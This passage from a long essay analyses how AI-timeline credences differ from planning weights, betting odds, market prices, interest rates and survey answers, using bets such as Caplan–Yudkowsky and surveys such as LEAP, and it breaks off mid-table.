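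MacAskill and Taylor's doubts are mostly about other things that grow with time. They estimate that the effective altruism community, a movement that supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by two to six between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other funders would also have had time to notice the problem, so each extra dollar or researcher would matter less. For work on making the future better after a takeover has been avoided, they tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more. Greenblatt had the most sympathy for this counterargument. He disagreed that most effort should go to such work and that its leverage is higher in longer timelines, but he was very uncertain about both.

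Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early AI somewhat more attention than its raw probability warrants, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early AI. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he agreed that short-timelines work is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. In his volcano analogy, the town should start on earthworks to divert the lava as well as plan an evacuation, because the eruption may be ten years away.

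The formula for decision weights makes Ord's distinction between hedging and betting more precise than he does. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. With a leverage of three, a community that gave the early scenario 43% of its effort would be hedging. A community that gave it 70% would be betting, unless its members could defend a leverage of more than nine. Without a number for leverage, people could disagree about whether the same allocation is a hedge or a bet.

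The same calculation shows how much of Ord's disagreement with Greenblatt is about AI. With a leverage of three for the next five years, Greenblatt's 50% gives a weight of 75%. Ord would need a leverage of 12 to get the same weight from his 20%. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, since Greenblatt's milestone, automated AI research, would probably come before Ord's, transformative AI. But even if they agreed about leverage, their plans would still be quite different.

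Leverage also varies greatly between projects. Ord gives the example of a project that takes five years to pay off and loses 20%, or even 50%, of its expected value because AI might come first. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quicker alternative, it is still much the better choice. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it in about half of cases after allowing for AI.

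A multiplier of three is therefore more useful for deciding how a whole field should divide its effort than for deciding what any one member should do. In Wiblin's summary, Ord thinks somebody should be addressing each plausible timeframe, but individuals needn't hedge across all of them.

### What the separate factors can settle

Printing the factors makes this dispute easier to follow and parts of it easier to resolve. Ord and Greenblatt can argue about the five-year probability as a question about AI, and they will eventually find out who was closer. A student can learn that the exact multiplier doesn't affect the choice of degree. But nobody can observe the leverage of work in a scenario that didn't happen, and it is hard to measure even in the one that did. Two people with the same evidence can disagree indefinitely about whether the multiplier is two or ten, so someone who wants a certain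 plan may find it easier to adjust the leverage than the credence. That is still better than adjusting the credence, because other people are less likely to repeat a leverage estimate as a fact about AI.

Settling the dispute also requires knowing how the AI safety field now divides its effort across timelines, and none of these writers has that figure. Levin isn't sure that the present division is far from his 44, 24, 19 and 13%. Ord sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but says it is hard to know the full portfolio. Delaney suggests that somebody should analyse how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline. Until someone does, Levin and Ord could agree on every probability and multiplier and still disagree about whether the field should shift its effort toward early AI or away from it.

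## Betting odds on AI and the beliefs behind them

Some people trust bets more than forecasts because nobody loses money by publishing a credence or a leverage estimate that is wrong. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet "a tax on bullshit", a line he repeated in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). People may talk more carefully when they have money at stake, but the odds they accept also depend on what the money will be worth to them, and AI could change that more than almost anything else people bet on.

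### From a credence to a price

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2029 and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays a price π gains 1 − π if AGI arrives in time and loses π if it doesn't. Let p be her credence, v₁ the value to her of an extra dollar if AGI arrives, and v₀ its value if AGI doesn't. For a small stake, she breaks even when

p × v₁ × (1 − π) = (1 − p) × v₀ × π

which rearranges to

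π / (1 − π) = [p / (1 − p)] × (v₁ / v₀)

A bettor's break-even odds on AGI are the odds implied by her credence, multiplied by the ratio of a dollar's value to her if AGI arrives to its value if it doesn't. A credence of 20% implies odds of 1 to 4. If she expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much after AGI, perhaps because everyone will be rich, her break-even odds are 1 to 16, and she should pay no more than about 6 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives.

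This is the weighting formula again, with the value of a dollar in place of leverage. A researcher could consistently believe early AGI is 20% likely, give it 43% of her planning and bet on it at 6%. The ratio can also raise the price. Someone who expects AGI to take their job, and who owns no shares in the companies that would profit, might need money twice as much afterwards. That person should pay up to 33 cents for the same ticket, as a kind of insurance.

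Practical matters lower the price further. In this table, each row adds one more consideration to those above it.

| What the buyer allows for | Most she should pay |
|---|---|
| Her 20% credence alone | 20 cents |
| A dollar being worth a quarter as much after AGI | 5.9 cents |
| A 10% chance that the seller never pays | 5.3 cents |
| Four years without the 5% a year, after inflation, that she could have earned elsewhere | 4.4 cents |
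| Lowering her credence to 15% because somebody is keen to sell | 3.1 cents |

An observer who took 3 cents as her original belief would underestimate it by a factor of more than six. The belief itself changes only in the last row, because a stranger's eagerness to sell suggests that the stranger knows something. The philosophical paper *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* makes the general point that the bets people accept reflect what they would believe if offered the bet, which may differ from what they believe now.

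Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that an expert's other stakes in an event can distort the probabilities that formal methods elicit, even when the payments for accuracy are well designed.

### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that the optimist would pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, or if someone who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

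It is tempting to read these terms as a 50% chance of doom, since Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and risks $200. But he has the use of the $100 for 13 years. If he can earn a real return of r on it, he breaks even at

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

That gives 35% if r is 2%, 17% if it is 4%, and zero if it is about 5.5%. When Caplan announced the bet, he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Another commenter thought the outcome depended most on whether both men, or their estates, would remember to settle up in 2030.

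Yudkowsky's reasons for the bet had little to do with interest. In 2016 he had lost two multi-thousand-dollar bets, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from the fact that this was the request that had come to mind. Years later, in a LessWrong argument over who had predicted what, a critic cited the bet as one of the things that implied a prediction. The critic had some excuse, since Yudkowsky's explanation was in a comment under somebody else's blog post, where few people would find it.

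*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the same arrangement with a shorter deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns on AI risk, $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. If it does, Caplan doubles his money in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. If Colbourn could otherwise invest or borrow at 5%, he would need a credence in doom of about 40% to break even.

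Colbourn's previous bet shows why even that inference is unreliable. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who wanted to increase his donations to animal welfare, sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Colbourn promised him €20,000 after inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought the money would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than nearly twice as much would in 2027. If a euro for PauseAI does more than twice as much good in 2024 as in 2027, the trade makes sense for him even if his credence in doom is zero. He also said that his main motivation was to show how serious he was. He did state a roughly 50% credence that he wouldn't have to repay because of doom, but nobody could have worked that out from the terms of the bet.

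Many commenters thought Colbourn had made a bad deal because he could borrow from a bank at far less than 100% interest over four years. He replied that banks had refused him because his income was small and irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year. Caplan writes that people who expect doom soon would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years if they took their view seriously, and that he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge, but it assumes that they would want to spend the money on themselves, that lenders would agree, and that they are nearly certain of doom. Someone with a 20% credence in doom by 2030 still expects an 80% chance of facing the debt.

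The person putting up the money also has to worry about being repaid. One commenter was wary of such bets because anyone who truly expects the world to end has little reason to set aside money for repayment. Colbourn had heard that a contract against his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, so he offered his public reputation as security.

### Offers that nobody took

Grilo has also kept open an offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against what they supposedly imply. In 2025 Greenblatt answered that $10,000 was perhaps too small to be worth it and suggested a larger bet, in which Grilo would send him $50,000 immediately and Greenblatt would send back $75,000 if AIs couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031.

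Greenblatt showed part of his calculation, which few bettors do. He reached $75,000 by increasing $50,000 by a fifth for the odds and then by 4.5% a year for interest. Without the interest, he would receive $50,000 and risk repaying $60,000, which breaks even at a credence of 17%. His actual credence was probably much higher. In 2026 he put the chance of fully automated AI research, a harder milestone, at 50% by March 2031. He may have wanted a margin to make the bet worth the trouble. He didn't give his probability in the comment, so a reader who treated the odds as his probability would have thought him a sceptic.

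Grilo turned the bet down. The sum was a large part of his savings, and he expected stocks to return more than 4.5%. He agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, but had doubts about whether that would cause an explosion in economic growth. Greenblatt wasn't sure that settling the terms was worth the time. In 2026, another AI safety researcher declined to give Grilo a median for a related forecasting question because the answer might depend on finicky details of the definitions.

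None of these reasons suggests that either side disbelieved its own forecasts, though onlookers often assume so. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an EA Forum essay, gives about 60% odds to the kind of future in which growth goes well above 10% a year and perhaps above 100%. One reader complained that the author would bet only on a single year of 10% growth in the next fifteen. The reader inferred that the author was wildly risk averse, didn't believe the essay or had left out caveats about dates. But someone who believed the forecast could also offer such a cautious bet because the winnings would arrive when they were worth least to them. If winnings were worth a quarter as much as money today, a 60% credence would justify paying at most 27 cents for a bet that returns a dollar.

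Greenblatt's proposal was a partial remedy because he wanted a milestone that would come before it was too late for people to intervene. A bet that settles early pays out while money still has roughly its present value, so its odds reflect belief more closely. But they reflect beliefs only about the earlier event, and Grilo's answer shows how two people can agree about that event and disagree about what comes after it.

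### The 2026 bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed on a bet over two days on X, and three other people joined in. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. The document gives the odds as 4:1 and adds, "Implied probability of the fast-growth scenario: 20%."

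Nobody in the bet has to believe that 20%. It would be the dividing line between the two sides if a dollar were worth the same to them with or without fast growth. Otherwise the line moves:

| Value of a dollar after fast growth, relative to no fast growth | Credence at which 4:1 breaks even |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| 87% as much | 22% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |
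| A tenth as much | 71% |

The 87% row describes someone whose income rises 15% with the economy and who gets half as much benefit from a dollar each time their income doubles. So if fast growth stopped after a year, the correction would be small, and 20% would be a decent guide to bettors' credences. If it continued for a decade, or if the bettors own a lot of AI stock, the correction could be large. If a dollar under fast growth were worth a quarter of what it is today, people would need a credence above 50% to bet on fast growth, and someone who thought it 45% likely should still bet against it.

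The bet's terms remove some of the other gaps between odds and beliefs. Nobody puts money into escrow, so nobody gives up interest, and the stakes rise with consumer prices. The bet relies on the parties' honour, but if fast growth happens, the losers will probably be able to pay. This makes it more reliable than the doomsday bets, in which the person who owes the money expected not to survive.

If MacAskill wins, Moll will send $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks instead of paying MacAskill. MacAskill's ratio therefore depends partly on how much good a donation would do after growth has already exploded, which could be a great deal or almost none.

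A single pair of odds can also cover outcomes in which money is worth very different amounts. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes staking $5,000 against $1,000 from Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. He breaks even at a credence of 17% if money keeps its value. If a dollar's value instead falls in proportion as the economy grows, he would need a credence of 44% if he had only the boom in mind, or 9% if he had only the collapse in mind. We therefore can't infer either man's credence from the terms, whether for each outcome or for the two together.

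### What market prices measure

In prediction markets, many people trade tickets like the one above, and journalists usually report the price as a probability. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justifies this. He assumed that traders care only about expected winnings, take the price as given and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader then bets their whole budget on one side. If the market balances at 20 cents, a fifth of the traders must think the event is more than 20% likely and the rest less likely.

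A price of 20 cents fits an average belief anywhere from 4% to 36%. The four-fifths of traders who are selling could all be near 0% or all just under 20%, and the buyers could be just over 20% or near 100%. In general, at a price of π the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π².

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, 2006) replied that real traders are more cautious. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to traders, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common attitudes to risk, and with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually stays within about a point of the average. They tested this on the 2004 US presidential election. The day before the vote, a contract paying $1 if George W. Bush won cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win.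 Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average probability of a Bush win that was consistent with both figures was close to 55%.

The reply seems convincing for elections, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, so nobody uses the ticket as a hedge. Bush's re-election changed the value of a dollar very little, whereas AGI might change it a great deal. If every trader thought AGI 20% likely and expected a dollar to lose three-quarters of its value if it arrived, the ticket would trade at about 6 cents, and their agreement would make that price look more trustworthy.

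Long waits also distort prices by tying up traders' money. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent ticket is worth 60 cents. The expected 10-cent gain is a good return if the market settles tomorrow, but if it settles in five years, an index fund would probably do better. Earlier theory suggests that this pushes prices toward 50%, because at a low price the buyer ties up much less money than the seller. One study of 1,787 markets found such a bias for events far in the future. If early AGI is unlikely, this bias pushes its price up while the falling value of money pushes it down, and nobody can tell from the price how far the two effects cancel.

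The two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. Maresca simulated the effect with language models as traders. Moving the settlement date from four days to two years away biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in the study of real markets. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. AI traders may behave more sensibly than people, but even if the result holds for people, interest compensates traders only for waiting, not for changes in what their winnings will buy.

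### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors trade far more money in government bonds than in any market on AGI, and some economists think bond prices show what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make the world economy grow more than 30% a year or to cause human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so lenders would demand higher returns. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries, Chow and his co-authors found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

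In an earlier version on the EA Forum, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting AI timelines of zero to ten years. Readers could either lengthen their own timelines or, if they thought markets were wrong, borrow cheaply.

An interest rate is also a product of probability and the value of money. Suppose the economy normally grows 2% a year and a dollar's value falls in proportion as people get richer. A 1% chance of extinction next year raises the one-year real rate by about one percentage point, because lenders who die get no value from being repaid. A 5% chance of 30% growth raises it by about as much, because a dollar would lose roughly a fifth of its value. Someone who saw only the rate couldn't tell which of these beliefs had raised it.

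It is also unclear whether people with short timelines could move interest rates. One objector on the EA Forum argued that a savvy investor can't get rich by betting on short timelines, because the bet ties up money until money stops mattering. The sensible response, on this view, is to spend more now, and the objector estimated that something like tens of millions of people would have to do so before global rates changed.

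Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. In theory, yields should instead rise if news of AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or extinction.

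In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth or 0.098 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. It seems strange that a better chatbot would make investors less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, under which expected growth can be rising. For example, AI profits may go to people who save a lot, or may make government debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously but that their data can't show what investors expect from it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of another paper by Maresca, in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero.

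Andrews and Farboodi also point out that an investor's money may have no value after extinction, or in a world so rich that nobody lacks anything. In that case, an asset's price doesn't reflect those outcomes, however likely they are, just as a scenario in which someone can do nothing useful gets no decision weight. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about the worlds where money still has value, so a change in that ratio is evidence about those worlds alone.

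### A labelled bet

Readers could safely take a bet as evidence of belief if it stated the credence first, then the odds and the stake, then each adjustment between the credence and the odds. The researcher might write, "I think AGI before 2029 is 20% likely. I'm offering to buy at 5 cents, for $500, because I expect a dollar to be worth a quarter as much afterwards and I see a 10% chance that you won't pay." The bet would also mention any purpose besides winning, such as publicity or getting money to a charity sooner. Readers could then dispute the 20% credence and the lower value of a dollar after AGI separately.

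Grilo's 2024 announcement comes closest to reporting beliefs separately from betting odds. He put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million and quoted Colbourn's view that AGI was up to five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Assuming he could otherwise earn 5% a year, he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment for the bet to be worthwhile, and he expected 90%. Colbourn gave his own credence and motives in the comments. Readers still argued at length about whether the bet was rational, focusing on interest, collateral and the value of early donations, but hardly anyone mistook the terms for a forecast.

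Such labels are rare. Greenblatt separated the interest from the odds but did not state his credence. The growth bet's document carefully specifies which inflation index to use but gives no credences. Its "implied probability" label is arguably worse than no label, because it applies the word "probability" to a number that neither side has endorsed.

### Whether betting disciplines beliefs

Betting makes people define their claims. Within two days, Moll and MacAskill went from talking about explosive growth to settling on a rule about one official data series. They agreed that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, and that the population figure would include only humans even if statisticians started counting AIs. An earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, counts a jump of over 30% in world energy use as well as one in output.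 Karnofsky had Caplan agree to include production by AIs in outer space. Forecasters who had to write terms like these would argue less about what they had meant.

Bets constrain the probability itself less. Accepting a bet limits the bettor's probability on only one side, and that limit depends on a ratio that bettors rarely disclose. The stakes are often too small for a loss to hurt, as a commenter complained of Caplan and Yudkowsky's $100. Publicity can also make bad odds worth accepting. One EA Forum commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a sign of their beliefs when they expect to lose money and hope to draw attention to their cause, because this makes everyone else's bets harder to interpret.

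Betting might not reveal that a forecaster's credence has drifted. Suppose the researcher's credence rises from 20% to 43% because she has mistaken her planning share for a forecast. If money is worth a quarter as much to her after AGI, she will now pay up to 16 cents for the ticket, up from 6. If the true chance is still 20%, tickets bought at 16 cents make a profit on average, so her betting record would look good even though she was paying more than the tickets are worth to her, since the winnings come when she needs them least.

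## What surveys and public statements about AI timelines report

Most of the dates the public hears for advanced AI come from company leaders and surveys, not from bets. To use such a date, a reader needs the probability attached to it, the conditions it assumes, and some idea of whether the speaker is deferring to others. If the speaker also wants to influence what others work on, the reader needs to know how much weight the speaker's plans give to early AI.

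### Dates from company leaders

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said he expected AI systems amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Ord quotes both statements in his essay for Forethought.

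"Most likely" describes only a mode. The February statement gives an early date and a late one but no median. Readers can still narrow down Amodei's median by combining the two dates. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the average over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is 19% a year. If 2026 and 2027 are the most likely years, they must have at least 38% between them, and the median can't be later than 2028. Few readers will do this calculation, and it fails if Amodei changed his mind in between or was referring to different systems.

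Amodei's January date appeared in an essay arguing for controls on chip exports to China. Ord points out that such controls may backfire by 2035, because they give China a reason and enough time to build its own chip industry. The case for them is therefore stronger if AI comes early. Readers saw the date as part of a policy argument, but that doesn't show that the stakes influenced it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Taken literally, this means a probability above 50% that AGI arrives before late January 2029. Ord calculated that the early 2026 distribution from Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 28% chance of arrival during the same term. Altman therefore sounded considerably more confident, though the two may have meant different things by AGI.

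Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI might come in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that". He didn't say how likely that range was. In December 2024, Elon Musk put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

### How surveys of AI researchers word their questions

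In surveys, people give numbers, but the numbers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Adamczewski (2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*) reanalysed the 2023 round of the largest survey, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The organisers asked half of them how likely a milestone was within a fixed number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a fixed probability.

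The second group's median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 years.

Another version of the question asked when machines could carry out every occupation. The answers were much later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, and researchers asked for the chance within 20 years gave 2%. In the combined results, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. Adamczewski found that people had reported the task date far more widely. He combined both versions and got a median of 2073, but he recommends giving two points on the distribution instead, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even those points don't show how much researchers disagreed,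 since the middle half gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

In the first round of the survey, in 2016, the task date was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, leaves open whether the move to 2047 reflects real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date fits the habit, since it was 24 years away when the researchers answered, but the 2061 date was 45 years away, so habit alone seems a poor explanation.

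The same survey had separate questions about risks and priorities. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. Readers can't calculate either answer from the other, but they are unlikely to confuse the two.

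Some survey questions combine a forecast with a judgment about priorities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% did. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could answer differently because one thinks early preparation is useful and the other doesn't. Agreement therefore doesn't show when a respondent expects AGI or how useful they think early preparation is. Field also uses "timelines" for when respondents would *like* people to build AGI, and reports that experts who see AI as a controllable tool prefer shorter timelines. A reader skimming the charts could mistake this preference for a forecast.

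### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has repeatedly surveyed the same people since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the institute wants to score their accuracy later, it asks some unusual questions.

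One question in the first wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute called a 23% chance in its first report.

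An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose a panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress isn't. If she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, she should answer 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. A panelist with the same expectations who answers 23% has a credence of only about 4%.

Two EA Forum users noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. But nobody can correct the answers, because some panelists probably misread the question too, as one superforecaster admitted he had. The institute defended asking about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, but the panel's votes can be counted. A critic suggested also asking for the plain probability, so that readers would know what panelists believed and the institute would still have a question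 it could score.

The critics also objected that panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less still had to vote for "slow", so a vote for "slow" could mean anything from modest progress to almost none.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a better question but gave respondents a misleading hint. It asked economists and others for the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice. Before answering, respondents read that the average LEAP expert expected 22.3% of panelists to choose "rapid". That figure is an expected vote share rather than the probability they were asked for, and they may have deferred to it. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's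 summary calls this the chance of the scenario "materializing" and leaves out the panel's vote. The two probabilities probably differ little here, because a majority of experts should usually recognise rapid progress.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and then the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

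The 2050 median applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% by 2065, so their overall median would be in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The institute stated the condition clearly, but a writer who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves it out and puts their overall median about seven years too early.

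Conditions matter even more in the next wave, on catastrophes in which more than 10% of people die within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe that AI causes:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
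| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately helps planners, who may want to prepare mainly for rapid progress. To get an overall credence, a reader also needs the probability of each scenario. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 20% to rapid progress and 24% to slow. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the risks in the other two, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. Someone who plans for rapid progress and quotes only the 10% would be presenting the risk under rapid progress as the overall risk.

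LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by importance. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Repeated answers like these could show drift, but these questions don't cover how panelists divide their own effort.

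### Beliefs and priorities at the Summit on Existential Security

One survey asked the same people about both timelines and priorities. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed attendees before the meeting and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

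Respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% therefore includes both outcomes that some respondents considered terrible and outcomes that they didn't.

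The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not it was actually used to do so. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Several respondents said including physical work had made their dates later. One said they would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

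The organisers then asked whether people working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on human takeovers that AI makes possible, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, with an average of +0.78. Work on misaligned AI taking over averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less.

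This split may arise because people choose their priorities to suit their timelines. If AGI is five years away, there is little time left to make it safe, so work on misaligned AI is urgent. People's priorities could also affect their timelines, if working on scenarios in which companies lose control of their AIs, many of which are set in the next few years, makes early AGI seem more likely. Or both answers may have the same cause. People who think AI will soon automate its own development would tend to expect AGI early and also expect humans to lose control of it.

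The choice of whom to invite could also produce the pattern. People who expect AGI late may be less likely to be invited for their concern about misaligned AI, and more likely to be invited for another concern, such as authoritarian governments. Late timelines would then be correlated with other priorities among attendees, even if the two were unrelated in the wider field.

All four explanations fit the answers, which come from a single month, so the organisers could learn more by asking the same people again. In the autumn of 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. If the attendees who did so now want more work on misaligned AI, that would suggest their beliefs drive their priorities. If their priorities had already changed before the report, that would suggest the reverse.

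The answers about resources aren't planning weights either. Someone who thinks misaligned AI should get 60% of the effort, and believes it already gets 70%, would answer "less". One commenter also suspected that some attendees voted for more of everything, while others treated the total as fixed and so had to give something a negative score.

The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held a particular set of views, recommended memos by prominent members of that group, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers agree on. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. If he is right, this resembles an information cascade, except that the organisers selected for agreement before anyone deferred to others.

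An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda. That is a fair answer to the worry about the reading list, but not to the one about invitations. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The Summit's 2033 figure is therefore a useful guide to what this community believes, but weak evidence about AI.

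### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Companies' safety ratings are decisions about precautions, but they can also look like beliefs about what a model can do, especially when quoted without the company's explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed that threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word in the system card for GPT-5 that August, and used similar language about hacking ability when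 it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Such ratings depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as on how likely the capability is. If leaving out necessary safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, a company should add them whenever its credence that they are needed is above about 5%.

### Who reports what

The table covers ten statements and surveys, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. They are prominent and varied but not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is.

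| Source | Probability with a date | Deference | Conditions | Planning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | In words | Not stated | None stated | None |
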